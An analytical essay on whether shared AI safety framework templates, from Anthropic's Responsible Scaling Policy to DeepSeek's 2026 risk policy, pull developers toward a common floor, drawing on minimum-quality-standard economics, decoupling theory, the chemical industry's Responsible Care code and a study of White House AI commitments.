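# Do template safety policies pull AI developers toward a common floor?

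## What a template safety policy is and how one spread among AI developers

A template policy is a text that organisations can adopt, whole or with changes, whether it was written for that purpose or began as one organisation's own policy. Towns adopt model building codes, programmers release software under standard licences, and companies sign contracts on a trade body's form. Since 2023, most leading AI developers have published safety frameworks, which set out how they will assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models, such as the risk that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Most follow the structure, and often the vocabulary, of a few early texts.

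People disagree about how this copying affects safety. Some expect all developers to settle at the template's minimum, including those who would otherwise have done more. Others expect the template to raise the standards of the developers who would have done least, while leaving the leaders free to go further. Still others doubt that it does much beyond spreading wording. They use the term "decoupling" for when an organisation adopts a policy on paper but doesn't change its practice.

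### Model texts, first movers and checklists

The simplest kind of template is a model text that its drafter offers for reuse. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has written several for AI developers. It wrote its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) from the standpoint of an imaginary developer, with sample wording in some places and blanks in others, and released it into the public domain. It issued another sample in French and Chinese too. METR presents its drafts as illustrations and does not recommend that anyone adopt them, but a company that has no policy and little time to write one could adopt a draft quickly.

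A first mover's policy can also serve as a template without being offered as one. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote its Responsible Scaling Policy for itself, but the policy gave other developers a worked example to imitate. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of the Anthropic policy since September 2023, so a company that borrowed from the original and never checked for updates would now be eight revisions behind.

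A checklist, by contrast, lists what existing policies have in common. METR compiled one in August 2024 from the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The UK government had earlier listed possible safety practices alongside links to the companies' own policies.

The type of template affects what a company copies from it. A company that adopts a model text copies its wording, and so takes on its gaps as well as its strengths. A checklist provides headings, and a company can put demanding or weak commitments under each. A first mover's policy provides a level of ambition as well as a structure, but a company may copy only the structure.

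In practice, these sorts overlap. METR based its 2025 sample policy mainly on the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and secondarily on its own checklist, which it had drawn from the early company policies. Drafters also carry text between companies. In *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos (2025) mentions that SaferAI, which he founded and which advises governments and companies on AI risk management, co-wrote the framework of G42, a developer in Abu Dhabi. Because text can spread by so many routes, a resemblance between two frameworks does not by itself show which one influenced the other.

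### From one policy to twelve

METR proposed such a policy in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. The larger push came from governments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Under this voluntary agreement, each promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks. The signatories included Google, Microsoft, Meta, South Korea's Samsung and Naver, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025. Signatories had to explain how they would assess their models' risks and in what circumstances they might not deploy a model. The agreement therefore set the topics a framework had to cover but left the level of commitment largely to each company.

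By March 2025 twelve developers had published safety frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), updated that December, lists the same twelve. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, found that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025. Combined with METR's count for March, this means that almost all the growth came in the first three months of the year, around the follow-up summit in Paris. That timing looks more like companies keeping a public promise at the summit than gradually imitating one another, although they had earlier frameworks to consult when they wrote their own.

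Eight of the twenty signatories were not among the twelve. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published no frontier safety policy: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu. Of the other two, IBM had summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The same six were on METR's list from March 2025, nine months earlier.

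The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine large developers, covers only two of the six, Mistral and Zhipu (by then called Z.ai). It found that both still had no framework in June 2026, two years after they promised one.

The format has also reached DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that never signed the Seoul commitments. DeepSeek published a risk management policy on 3 December 2026. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, it covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and sorts unreleased models into three risk tiers. The Seoul wording had reached China well before that. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) noted that a set of Chinese industry commitments used language similar to the Seoul text on testing for severe threats and on transparency. At the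 time, Zhipu was the only Chinese company that had signed in Seoul.

AI developers keep signing new shared texts. Six American companies signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed a French appeal that includes a promise of shutdown mechanisms. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the appeal lacks means of enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Signing is also distinct from publishing a framework. Mistral had signed an earlier text in Seoul but had published no framework by June.

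### Inside a typical framework

METR counts nine common elements, but a newcomer can read a framework as six parts.

The policy opens by listing the threats it covers, most commonly biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation and misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developer did not intend. Cohere, which sells to businesses, instead lists malware, child sexual exploitation, insecure code and discriminatory outputs. Two companies can therefore both have a policy with little overlap in the threats they promise to watch for.

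The framework then sets capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. The developer tests its models for these abilities, ideally in a way that draws out the most a model can do, since a careless test would make a dangerous model look harmless. There are two main types of safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run the model without the developer's controls. Others limit what users can get out of the model once it is on sale.

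Many frameworks also contain a pause commitment, which is a promise to stop developing or deploying a model if the required safeguards are not ready. Under Meta's framework, as METR quoted it in 2025, Meta stops development if a model reaches the critical threshold and the company cannot reduce the risk. Oversight provisions name who checks that the company follows its own policy, such as a board, an internal committee or an outside reviewer. The last part is a revision clause, because developers expect to rewrite these documents as they learn more. They can also use this clause to withdraw a promise, as the Future of Life Institute's reviewers say Anthropic did with its pause commitment in 2026.

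The core of a template safety policy is an if-then rule. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the condition for biology and chemistry is a threshold called High. A model reaches it when it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices (people with only a basic technical background) that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures that assistance against what the tools available in 2021 already offered. If a model reaches High, OpenAI does not deploy it until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The next threshold is Critical, which a model reaches if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. At that level OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

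A competitor could copy this rule almost word for word and still end up with a much weaker one. It could write "experts" where OpenAI wrote "novices" in the threshold, so that the rule took effect later. It could also accept weaker safeguards or change who decides. Who decides is unsettled even at OpenAI, which the Future of Life Institute has urged to remove its leadership's power to overrule the internal safety advisory group.

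DeepSeek defines its risk tiers by comparison with other models, as 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. An L1 model is less capable in a given risk area than the strongest open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). An L2 model matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but falls short of the best models that companies keep under their own control. An L3 model matches or beats those as well. From L2 upward, an ethics committee must approve the release of the weights, and at L3 DeepSeek must also show a sufficient safety margin below its limit for acceptable risk. Like the earlier frameworks, the policy has named threats, tiers, safeguards and a committee. But DeepSeek's thresholds rise when a rival releases a stronger model, while OpenAI's threshold, which describes a novice with a pathogen, stays the same.

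### Three numbers instead of one floor

The floor is the lowest level of commitment or practice among a template's adopters. The phrase "common floor" is ambiguous, however. It can mean a minimum that everyone must meet and anyone may exceed, like a minimum wage, and in that sense a common floor is good. Critics who warn that a template pulls developers toward a common floor mean that developers above the floor lower their commitments or practices toward it.

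Convergence can be measured by the spread, which is the difference between the weakest and strongest adopters' scores on the same measure, but a smaller spread does not show whether the weakest improved or the strongest declined. If the weakest adopter scores 20 out of 100 and the strongest scores 80, the spread is 60. It would shrink to 30 if the strongest fell to 50 and the weakest stayed at 20, or if the weakest rose to 50 and the strongest stayed at 80. Telling these cases apart requires tracking the weakest, median and strongest adopters separately.

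The table below gives invented scores for the three views, assuming the template sets a level of 40. Text and practice start out equal.

| | Weakest | Median | Strongest | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the template | 20 | 45 | 80 | 60 |
| Leaders fall to the minimum | 40 | 40 | 45 | 5 |
| The weakest rise and leaders hold or rise | 40 | 55 | 85 | 45 |
| Wording converges: score for the text | 45 | 50 | 60 | 15 |
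| Wording converges: score for practice | 20 | 45 | 80 | 60 |

On these figures, both the pessimists, who expect leaders to fall, and the optimists, who expect laggards to rise, predict that the weakest adopter will improve. They disagree about the strongest adopter, so evidence that a template helped the laggards cannot settle their disagreement. An observer can detect decoupling, in which policy documents change but practice does not, only by scoring practice as well as text. Someone who read only the documents would see the weakest adopter rise and the strongest fall, and would wrongly report a real change in safety.

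Outsiders can score the policies as written. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in other industries. They work at SaferAI, which helped write G42's framework, so their score for G42 deserves some caution. It is harder to observe from outside whether developers follow their policies. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that most of the measures in its policy are fully implemented and operational, but this is the company's own account.

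The floor and the median also depend on which companies are counted. In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 grades for safety frameworks, the five companies with a published framework received B− (Anthropic), C+ (OpenAI), C (Google DeepMind), C− (Meta) and D (xAI), so the floor is D and the median is C. Including the other two companies in the index that signed in Seoul, Z.ai (D−) and Mistral (F), lowers the floor to F and the median to C−.

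Late adopters can create the same illusion when policies are compared over time. If a newcomer publishes a weak policy, the floor drops even if every earlier adopter has kept or strengthened its own, so a researcher who wants to know whether adopters changed their policies has to track the same companies between dates. Even then, the data don't show why a policy changed. A leading developer might weaken its policy because the template permits it, or because a rival has released a stronger model. To distinguish these causes, the researcher has to compare adopters with developers who never adopted the template or look closely at what changed just before the revision.

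## The view that templates raise the weakest and leave leaders free to do more

Some optimists expect a template to improve the leading developers as well as the least careful ones. They think each leader will want to stay ahead of the companies that are catching up, and they call this a "race to the top". This is a separate claim, since a template could raise the weakest adopter without improving the strongest.

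### Example, proof and reputation

Anthropic hoped from the start that other companies would copy its policy. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), it wrote that its approach to risk should be "exportable", and that it aimed to "set a new industry standard that encourages widespread adoption of similar frameworks". When it released version 3.0 the following February, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had hoped announcing a policy would lead other companies to introduce similar ones, which would give rivals a reason to strengthen their safeguards. It had also hoped that the policies would in time become voluntary industry standards or inform laws.

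Anthropic counts this part of its plan as a success because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic did, and Google DeepMind eight months after. This order fits Anthropic's account, but Anthropic is judging its own influence, and METR was promoting such policies to the whole industry at the time. Rivals may also have copied only the structure, so the claim that they copied the stronger provisions needs separate evidence.

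A published commitment can also show rivals that a safeguard is feasible. Until one company has used a safeguard, others can argue that it would cost too much or spoil the product. Anthropic described its policy as a "proof of concept", and in May 2025 it switched on its ASL-3 safeguards, which include filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and security meant to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic reports that it did this alone and at reasonable cost. A regulator can now cite a working example when a company says such measures are impractical.

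Only safeguards that a company has put into use can serve as proof in this way. A promise about future models shows little more than that the company was willing to write it down. Experience can also count against a safeguard. Anthropic now thinks some of the stricter measures in its earlier policy may be impossible without collective action, and it has turned several of them into recommendations for the industry.

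The other main argument concerns reputation. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga and colleagues, 2024) proposes that outsiders grade each framework from A to F on seven criteria, such as how robust it is to mistakes in risk assessment. Many AI companies want the public to see them as responsible, so a company might improve its framework because it received a poor grade or because it wants to be "best in class". According to the paper, this depends on the grades being public and on people regarding them as legitimate.

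The paper gives reasons to doubt that outsiders can easily meet the second condition. Most members of the public lack the expertise to judge a framework, and companies may overstate how good theirs are. Graders would have to make many judgement calls, so their scores might be inconsistent. The paper suggests surveys, expert workshops and audits as methods, but only auditors would see confidential information. Without audits, a company could earn a better grade by improving only the text of its framework.

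A reward for ranking first also motivates the leader less when its rivals are far behind. Anthropic already has the highest grade of any developer rated by the Future of Life Institute, a B−. If it values first place, it has little reason to aim for an A until a rival gets close. It has more reason to do so if governments or large customers care about the grade itself.

A company can also promise to keep up with its rivals. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has committed to making a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are more effective and it can do so at similar cost. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a post for the research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund welcome this promise as support for a race to the top and encourage other companies to copy it, but they worry that competitors will treat the rest of the revision as an excuse to weaken their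 own commitments. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds commitments to follow the company's own recommendations for the industry when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing so. If every company made and kept such promises, one company's improvement would spread to all, but a promise to match others does not give the leading company a reason to improve first.

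### What a minimum standard does to the better firm

Economists have studied a similar question in ordinary markets, namely how banning the worst products affects the best ones. Ronnen (1991), in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, showed that the firm with the better product may improve it even though it already meets the standard. The ban forces the weaker firm to improve, which makes the two products more alike and price competition fiercer. The better firm then raises its quality to restore some of the difference.

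For AI, "quality" would mean the strength of a developer's safety measures, to the extent that buyers value them, and the minimum standard would be a template that every developer actually follows.

A worked example shows how large the effect is. Two firms choose their quality, then their prices. Developing a product of quality *s* costs *s*²/2, and each unit costs nothing to produce. Buyers' taste for quality, *t*, is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each buyer buys one unit or nothing, and gains *ts* − *p* from buying a product of quality *s* at price *p*. The better firm's quality is H and the weaker firm's is L.

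Prices come first in the calculation, because each firm chooses its quality with the later price competition in mind. Buyers choose the better product if their taste is above (pH − pL)/(H − L), where pH and pL are the two prices. Those with a lower taste choose the weaker product, as long as their taste is above pL/L, and the rest buy nothing. Alvisi (2000), in *Quality Choice, Fixed Costs and Equilibrium in Models of Vertical Differentiation*, derives the prices at which neither firm can gain by changing its own:

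pH = 2H(H − L)/(4H − L)

pL = L(H − L)/(4H − L)

Both prices depend on the gap H − L. If the products were equally good, competition would drive both prices to zero, so the better firm has a strong reason to stay distinct.

The next step is to find the better firm's quality. Liao (2008), in *A Note on Market Coverage in Vertical Differentiation Models with Fixed Costs*, gives its profit, which is its revenue minus its development cost:

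4H²(H − L)/(4H − L)² − H²/2

Profit peaks where a little more quality would bring in exactly as much revenue as it costs. Dividing the extra revenue by the extra cost and setting the result to 1 gives:

4(4H² − 3HL + 2L²)/(4H − L)³ = 1

The same reasoning for the weaker firm gives H²(4H − 7L)/(4H − L)³ = L. Solving the two equations together gives H ≈ 0.2533 and L ≈ 0.0482, so H is about 5.25 times L.

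If a regulator sets a minimum of 0.06, the weaker firm, which would prefer a lower quality, moves to exactly 0.06. With L = 0.06 and H still at 0.2533, the left side of the better firm's equation is about 1.008. Extra quality would now earn the better firm 0.8% more than it costs, so the firm raises H until the left side falls back to 1, at about 0.2552.

| | No minimum | Minimum of 0.06 | Change |
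|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker firm's quality | 0.0482 | 0.0600 | +24% |
| Better firm's quality | 0.2533 | 0.2552 | +0.8% |
| Spread | 0.2051 | 0.1952 | −5% |
| Better firm's price | 0.1077 | 0.1037 | −4% |
| Better firm's profit | 0.0244 | 0.0225 | −8% |
| Share of people who buy either product | 78.7% | 79.7% | +1 point |

The floor rises by about a quarter, while the leader does little to stay ahead and improves by less than 1%, so the gap between them narrows. Buyers benefit because both products improve and the better one gets cheaper.

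A stricter minimum does not change that result much. With a minimum of about 0.096, twice the weaker firm's original quality, the weaker firm only just breaks even, and the leader's quality is about 0.264, 4% above where it began. If the minimum were any higher, the weaker firm would leave the market. The remaining firm would have no competitor to stay ahead of and, if the minimum allowed it, would choose a quality of 0.25, lower than before any regulation.

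A rise of under 1% among leaders would be far too small to detect in the scores that outsiders give to AI frameworks. If researchers find leaders improving a lot, something other than this mechanism is probably responsible.

### How the result changes with the market

Ronnen's result depends on the number of firms and on how they compete. If firms choose how much to produce and the market sets the price, competition is gentler, and the leader is hurt less when a rival becomes more similar. *A Dynamic Perspective on Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition* (Napel and Oldehaver, 2009) found that the leader still raises its quality in that case, but by at most about 5% of the increase in the weaker firm's quality, compared with 16% in the worked example above.

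Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, found that when firms compete on quantity, a mild minimum quality standard lowers total welfare, meaning the combined gains of firms and buyers. This measure leaves out people who never buy the product, whom a safety framework should mainly protect, so the result is weaker evidence against a safety standard than it may seem.

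It isn't obvious whether price or quantity competition better describes AI. Developers publish prices and change them often, as in Ronnen's model. But they also must secure computing capacity well before they sell it, and Napel and Oldehaver note that economists can interpret quantity competition as a choice of capacity followed by price competition.

In other models, a minimum standard lowers the leader's quality. Garella (2003), in *The Effects of Minimum Quality Standards*, studied two firms whose products differ in brand or design as well as quality, so some buyers prefer the weaker product. Every buyer purchases one of the two. Improving a product costs the same however many people buy it, so an improvement is worth more to a firm with more customers. When a minimum standard makes the weaker product more attractive, the leader loses customers, and some improvements it would otherwise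 have made no longer pay for themselves.

If improving quality costs the weaker firm twice as much as the leader, and Garella's measure of brand attachment equals 1, his formulas give unregulated qualities of about 0.356 for the leader and 0.156 for the weaker firm. A minimum of 0.20 lowers the leader's quality to 0.35. Garella's model may fit the AI market better than Ronnen's, because AI products differ in much besides safety, including writing style and how well they work with other software.

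Adding a third firm can also reverse the result. Pezzino (2006), in *Minimum quality standards with more than two firms under Cournot competition*, explains a 1998 model by Carlo Scarpa in which three firms compete on price. When the weakest firm has to improve, the middle firm improves too, to keep its distance, and this brings it closer to the leader. The leader then cuts its costs and lowers its quality instead of improving further, because competition has made the top position less profitable. Pezzino found that when the firms compete on quantity instead, the leader improves very slightly and the middle firm gets worse.

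The table shows how far the leader moves in each model for every 1.00 by which the weakest firm's quality rises.

| Market | Leader's change in quality |
|---|---|
| Two firms, price competition (worked example) | +0.16 |
| Two firms, quantity competition (Napel and Oldehaver) | +0.05 at most |
| Three firms, quantity competition (Pezzino) | +0.01 |
| Two firms, price competition, brand attachment of 1 (Garella) | −0.13 |
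| Three firms, price competition (Scarpa, as Pezzino reports) | Negative |

The effect also depends on the type of cost. In the worked example, a firm pays for quality once. Some AI safety costs are like this, such as the research needed to build a filter, but running the filter on every request adds a cost to each sale. Napel and Oldehaver, reviewing earlier work, explain that a minimum standard can widen the quality gap when higher quality raises the cost of each sale.

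Innovation may also weaken the result. *Minimum quality standard regulation and entrepreneurial innovation* (2019) models entrepreneurs who are uncertain whether their innovations will succeed. In this model, a minimum standard raises the expected quality of the weaker product but, under circumstances the author considers reasonable, lowers that of the better one.

### Whether buyers see safety and pay for it

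All the models so far, except the one on innovation, assume that buyers know how good each product is and that at least some buyers will pay more for higher quality. Both assumptions are doubtful for the severe risks that AI frameworks cover.

A customer can tell whether a model writes good code, but not whether its developer properly tested if it could help someone make biological weapons. Even a well-informed customer may not want to pay for that testing, because if someone used a model to start an epidemic, most of the victims would not be the developer's customers. Some customers may see a strict filter as a defect, because it sometimes blocks harmless requests.

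Ronnen notes that his results favour minimum standards more strongly when high-quality products also benefit people who don't buy them, as safety products do. This gives governments a good reason to want higher quality. But benefits to non-buyers bring the leading firm no extra revenue, and the leader in Ronnen's model improves only because buyers reward higher quality.

Napel and Oldehaver describe a 2007 model by Michael Kuhn in which a product has some basic benefit that doesn't depend on its quality. In that model, a minimum standard raises total welfare only if the basic benefit is small compared with the benefit from quality. If the basic benefit of AI is its usefulness and the quality is its safety, the basic benefit is probably far larger for many users.

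In *Minimum quality standard regulation under imperfect quality observability*, Chen and Serfes found that when buyers cannot observe quality perfectly and weak enforcement lets low-quality firms ignore the rules, a minimum standard can widen the gap between firms and raise prices relative to quality. Decoupling could easily produce this pattern among AI developers.

If customers suspect that any product might be dangerous, a credible minimum standard can also reassure them about all products. Garella and Petrakis (2004) found that this reassurance can increase what firms earn from improving quality, by enough to outweigh the competitive effects that reduce those earnings. A template would need some outside check to be credible enough to have this effect.

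Banks and government departments also buy AI, and they can refuse to sign a contract without evidence about safety. If they ask for the strongest available framework, the leader has a commercial reason to stay ahead, but it gains nothing by exceeding the template if they ask only whether a supplier has a framework.

### The California effect

Strict rules can also spread from one market to others. The political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995), after the state's limits on car emissions, which were stricter than the US federal ones. California was too large a market for carmakers to give up, and other states later adopted its rules. In Vogel's account, German carmakers that already built cleaner cars for export to the United States supported stricter standards in Europe, where their competitors would have to catch up.

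The effect depends on several conditions. The strict market must be large enough that firms will not leave it, and its regulator must be able to keep out products that break the rules. Making one version for every market must also be cheaper than making a strict version for one and a laxer version for the rest. The rule must apply to the product itself, because a firm can follow factory rules where they exist and manufacture differently elsewhere.

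California is now a test case for AI as well, because its law SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. The state has a large market and is home to many of the leading developers. But developers can easily write separate documents for different jurisdictions. Anthropic uses separate documents for legal requirements that exceed or differ from its voluntary policy. A legal requirement in California therefore need not change a company's general framework.

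Safeguards differ in how easily a company can limit them to one market. Developers usually train a model once and sell it in many countries. If one country required better protection for the model's weights, people everywhere would benefit, because a thief needs only one copy. But a developer could run a strict filter on users' requests in one country and a weaker one elsewhere. Vogel's mechanism should therefore work better for rules about security and training than for rules about paperwork or filters.

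The California effect and Ronnen's model also make opposite assumptions about what the leader wants. In Vogel's example, the leading firms have already paid to meet the strict standard, so they benefit when their rivals have to pay too. In the worked example, the leader sells high quality and loses 8% of its profit when its rival has to improve. A leader in that position would prefer a weak rule, and *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards* describes how it might get one. If the better firm can commit to a quality level before the regulator acts, the regulator sets a weaker standard than it otherwise would.

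If buyers pay for safety, the leading AI developer has a commercial reason to improve but also a reason to oppose a high minimum. If buyers don't, it has a reason to support a minimum that its rivals must also meet, but no commercial reason to go beyond it. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic said it would advocate for the whole industry to adopt its safeguards. This is consistent with either a market in which safety is mainly a cost or a company willing to give up some profit for safety.

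## The view that templates spread wording while competition and enforcement set practice

The economic models of minimum standards assume that firms obey the standards. An unenforced template may change only what companies write, while customers, rivals and regulators still determine what the companies do. Sociologists have studied this possibility since the 1970s.

### Why organisations keep policies they don't follow

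*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argues that organisations adopt formal rules and departments to gain legitimacy. Researchers kept finding that organisations ignored many of their own rules, yet formal rules and departments went on multiplying. Efficiency could not explain this growth if the rules and departments did little to coordinate the work. Legitimacy could, because an organisation that has the policies people expect finds it easier to raise money, keep public support and answer a charge of negligence, whether or not the policies achieve anything.

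Such policies often interfere with the work, because general rules don't fit every case and following them takes time and money. An organisation that dropped them would lose support, but one that checked its own compliance closely would create a public record of its failures. Many therefore keep the policy but loosen its connection to daily work by setting vague goals or not collecting data on results, a practice called decoupling. Nobody has to lie for this to happen, since staff and outsiders can sincerely believe that a policy works if nobody has checked. Meyer and Rowan expected organisations in the same industry to resemble one another on paper while differing widely in practice.

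Decoupling is harder where outsiders can judge the product. Meyer and Rowan pointed out that customers and governments can inspect a car, but that it is much harder to show that a school has produced a defective graduate. Safeguards against severe AI risks are more like schooling in this respect, because developers with excellent safeguards and developers with poor ones have the same record as long as no catastrophe happens.

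### What makes the texts alike

Six years later, two other sociologists, DiMaggio and Powell, described how such policies spread. In *The iron cage revisited* (1983, reprinted 2000), they named three pressures that make organisations more alike. Coercive pressure comes from governments and others on whom an organisation depends. Mimetic pressure leads organisations to imitate others when nobody knows what works. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members learn the same methods and take them from one employer to the next. None of the three depends on whether the policy is effective. The paper set out hypotheses about when these pressures are strong but did not test them (AcaWiki, *The iron cage revisited*).

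AI developers have faced all three. Governments asked them for frameworks in Seoul, and California now requires frameworks by law. The California statute, as quoted in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of safety rules and cases, describes publishing a framework as already "an industry best practice" among major developers. In this case, lawmakers made an existing voluntary practice compulsory.

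Imitation probably explains more of the wording. A company that had promised a framework by a summit deadline had little evidence about which safeguards work, but it could read what Anthropic and OpenAI had written. Copying their frameworks also gave it some protection from blame, since critics could not easily call a company reckless for doing what the most safety-conscious developers did.

The professional channel includes groups such as METR and SaferAI, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. It seems the most likely of the three channels to change practice as well as text. An engineer who moves between companies brings knowledge of how to run dangerous-capability tests, which a company cannot get by copying policy text about testing.

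### Responsible Care, a code without sanctions

Researchers can check the theory in the chemical industry by comparing what plant owners promised with the chemical releases that US law makes plants report. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. During that decade, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association made a code called Responsible Care a condition of membership. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations' environmental codes have appeared only in industries that the public and government distrust or consider unsafe, a description that also fits AI.

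Responsible Care listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for emissions. For example, it required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without stating how much. A company could meet that requirement by redesigning a production process or using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress every year, and no outsider had to check their assessments. When King and Lenox examined the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

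They used the plants' own emissions reports, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of those firms, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Since a pound of arsenic does more harm than a pound of rubbing alcohol, King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity:

E = Σ (w × e)

Here *e* is the number of pounds of a chemical that a facility released in a year, and *w* is 1 divided by the smallest spill, in pounds, that the facility must report as an emergency. That threshold is 1 pound for arsenic and 5,000 for isopropyl (rubbing) alcohol. A facility that released 10 pounds of arsenic and 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol would score 10 + 1 = 11.

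Large plants emit more, and some products are dirtier to make than others. For each year, King and Lenox therefore estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and measured how far each plant was above or below that figure. They then averaged these differences for each firm, giving more weight to its larger plants.

Firms were more likely to be members if they polluted more than similar firms, were large, were well known, or worked in dirtier branches of the industry. After joining, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members.

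King and Lenox's study gives good evidence that the code did not speed up its members' improvement, but only weak evidence that it slowed them down. When they compared each firm only with itself over time, which removes any fixed difference between members and non-members, the effect of membership was no longer statistically significant, partly because few firms joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

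The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, with faster cuts after 1990. But members improved no faster than they had before the code, so the acceleration came from non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have drawn critics' attention to the firms outside it. If so, comparing adopters with non-adopters would miss part of a template's effect, because the template would have changed the non-adopters too.

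Poor performers also tended to improve faster than good ones, whether or not they were members. Some of that improvement is chance, since a plant with an accidental release one year will usually look better the next. Chance could also explain a rising floor among the adopters of an AI template.

### Why poor performers join

A code without sanctions can attract the firms that least deserve its reputation, a problem economists call adverse selection. Suppose three members have true safety scores of 20, 50 and 80, and outsiders, who cannot tell them apart, treat each as a 50. Membership then raises the weakest firm's reputation by 30 points and lowers the strongest firm's by 30. If the strongest leaves, the average drops to 35, which is 15 points below the middle firm's true score, so that firm has a reason to leave as well.

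Members also have less reason to make an effort once they join, because the code shields them from criticism. After an accident, a member can argue that it was following accepted practice. *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox 2004) points out that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, so a careless firm bears only part of the consequences of its carelessness.

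King and Lenox found no sign of adverse selection in Responsible Care. Clean firms did not appear to be leaving, nor dirty ones rushing in. A company as large as DuPont has so much at stake in the industry's reputation that the code can be worth supporting even if other firms shirk.

Anthropic published its framework first and has the best grades, while several companies with no framework are near the bottom, so the early adopters among AI developers were not the worst performers. The more relevant danger is that a developer faces less pressure once it has adopted a framework, particularly if it adopted late and its framework uses the same headings as Anthropic's.

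King and Lenox contrast the chemical code with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the self-regulatory body of US nuclear plant operators. The institute twice gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its own assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. Nuclear operators also faced less economic competition, so the threat of a shutdown may not fully explain the institute's better record.

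By 2002 the chemical industry had replaced its old codes and added a security programme with mandatory outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an essay from Dartmouth's Tuck School of Business, King wrote that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and often on third parties to check compliance.

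### Promises to the White House

No one collects data on AI safeguards comparable to the records of toxic emissions. The nearest equivalent is a study of eight earlier voluntary commitments, which sixteen companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. They covered matters such as testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights and labelling AI-generated images. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For each company, two people independently searched the company's public disclosures for evidence that it had done what each indicator described by the end of 2024. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

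The sixteen companies that signed the same text scored 52% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after most of the others, scored lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 39%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were closer to what the first signatories were already doing.

| Commitment | Average score |
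|---|---|
| Labelling and tracing AI-generated content | 92.2% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34.4% |
| Protecting model weights | 16.7% |

The top figure overstates the companies' performance, because those that make no audio or images received the points automatically. Among the seven that do make them, the average was still 83.9%, higher than for any other commitment. Many of the seven follow a shared technical standard for attaching a record of origin to a file. At the low end, eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero for protecting model weights.

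Meyer and Rowan would predict this pattern, because anyone can check whether an image carries a label, but outsiders cannot see who has access to a company's servers. However, the scoring method would produce the same pattern even if every company protected its weights well. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had disclosed, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. A zero therefore means the company published no adequate evidence, not that it broke its promise. Some of the companies also barely develop models and have few weights to protect.

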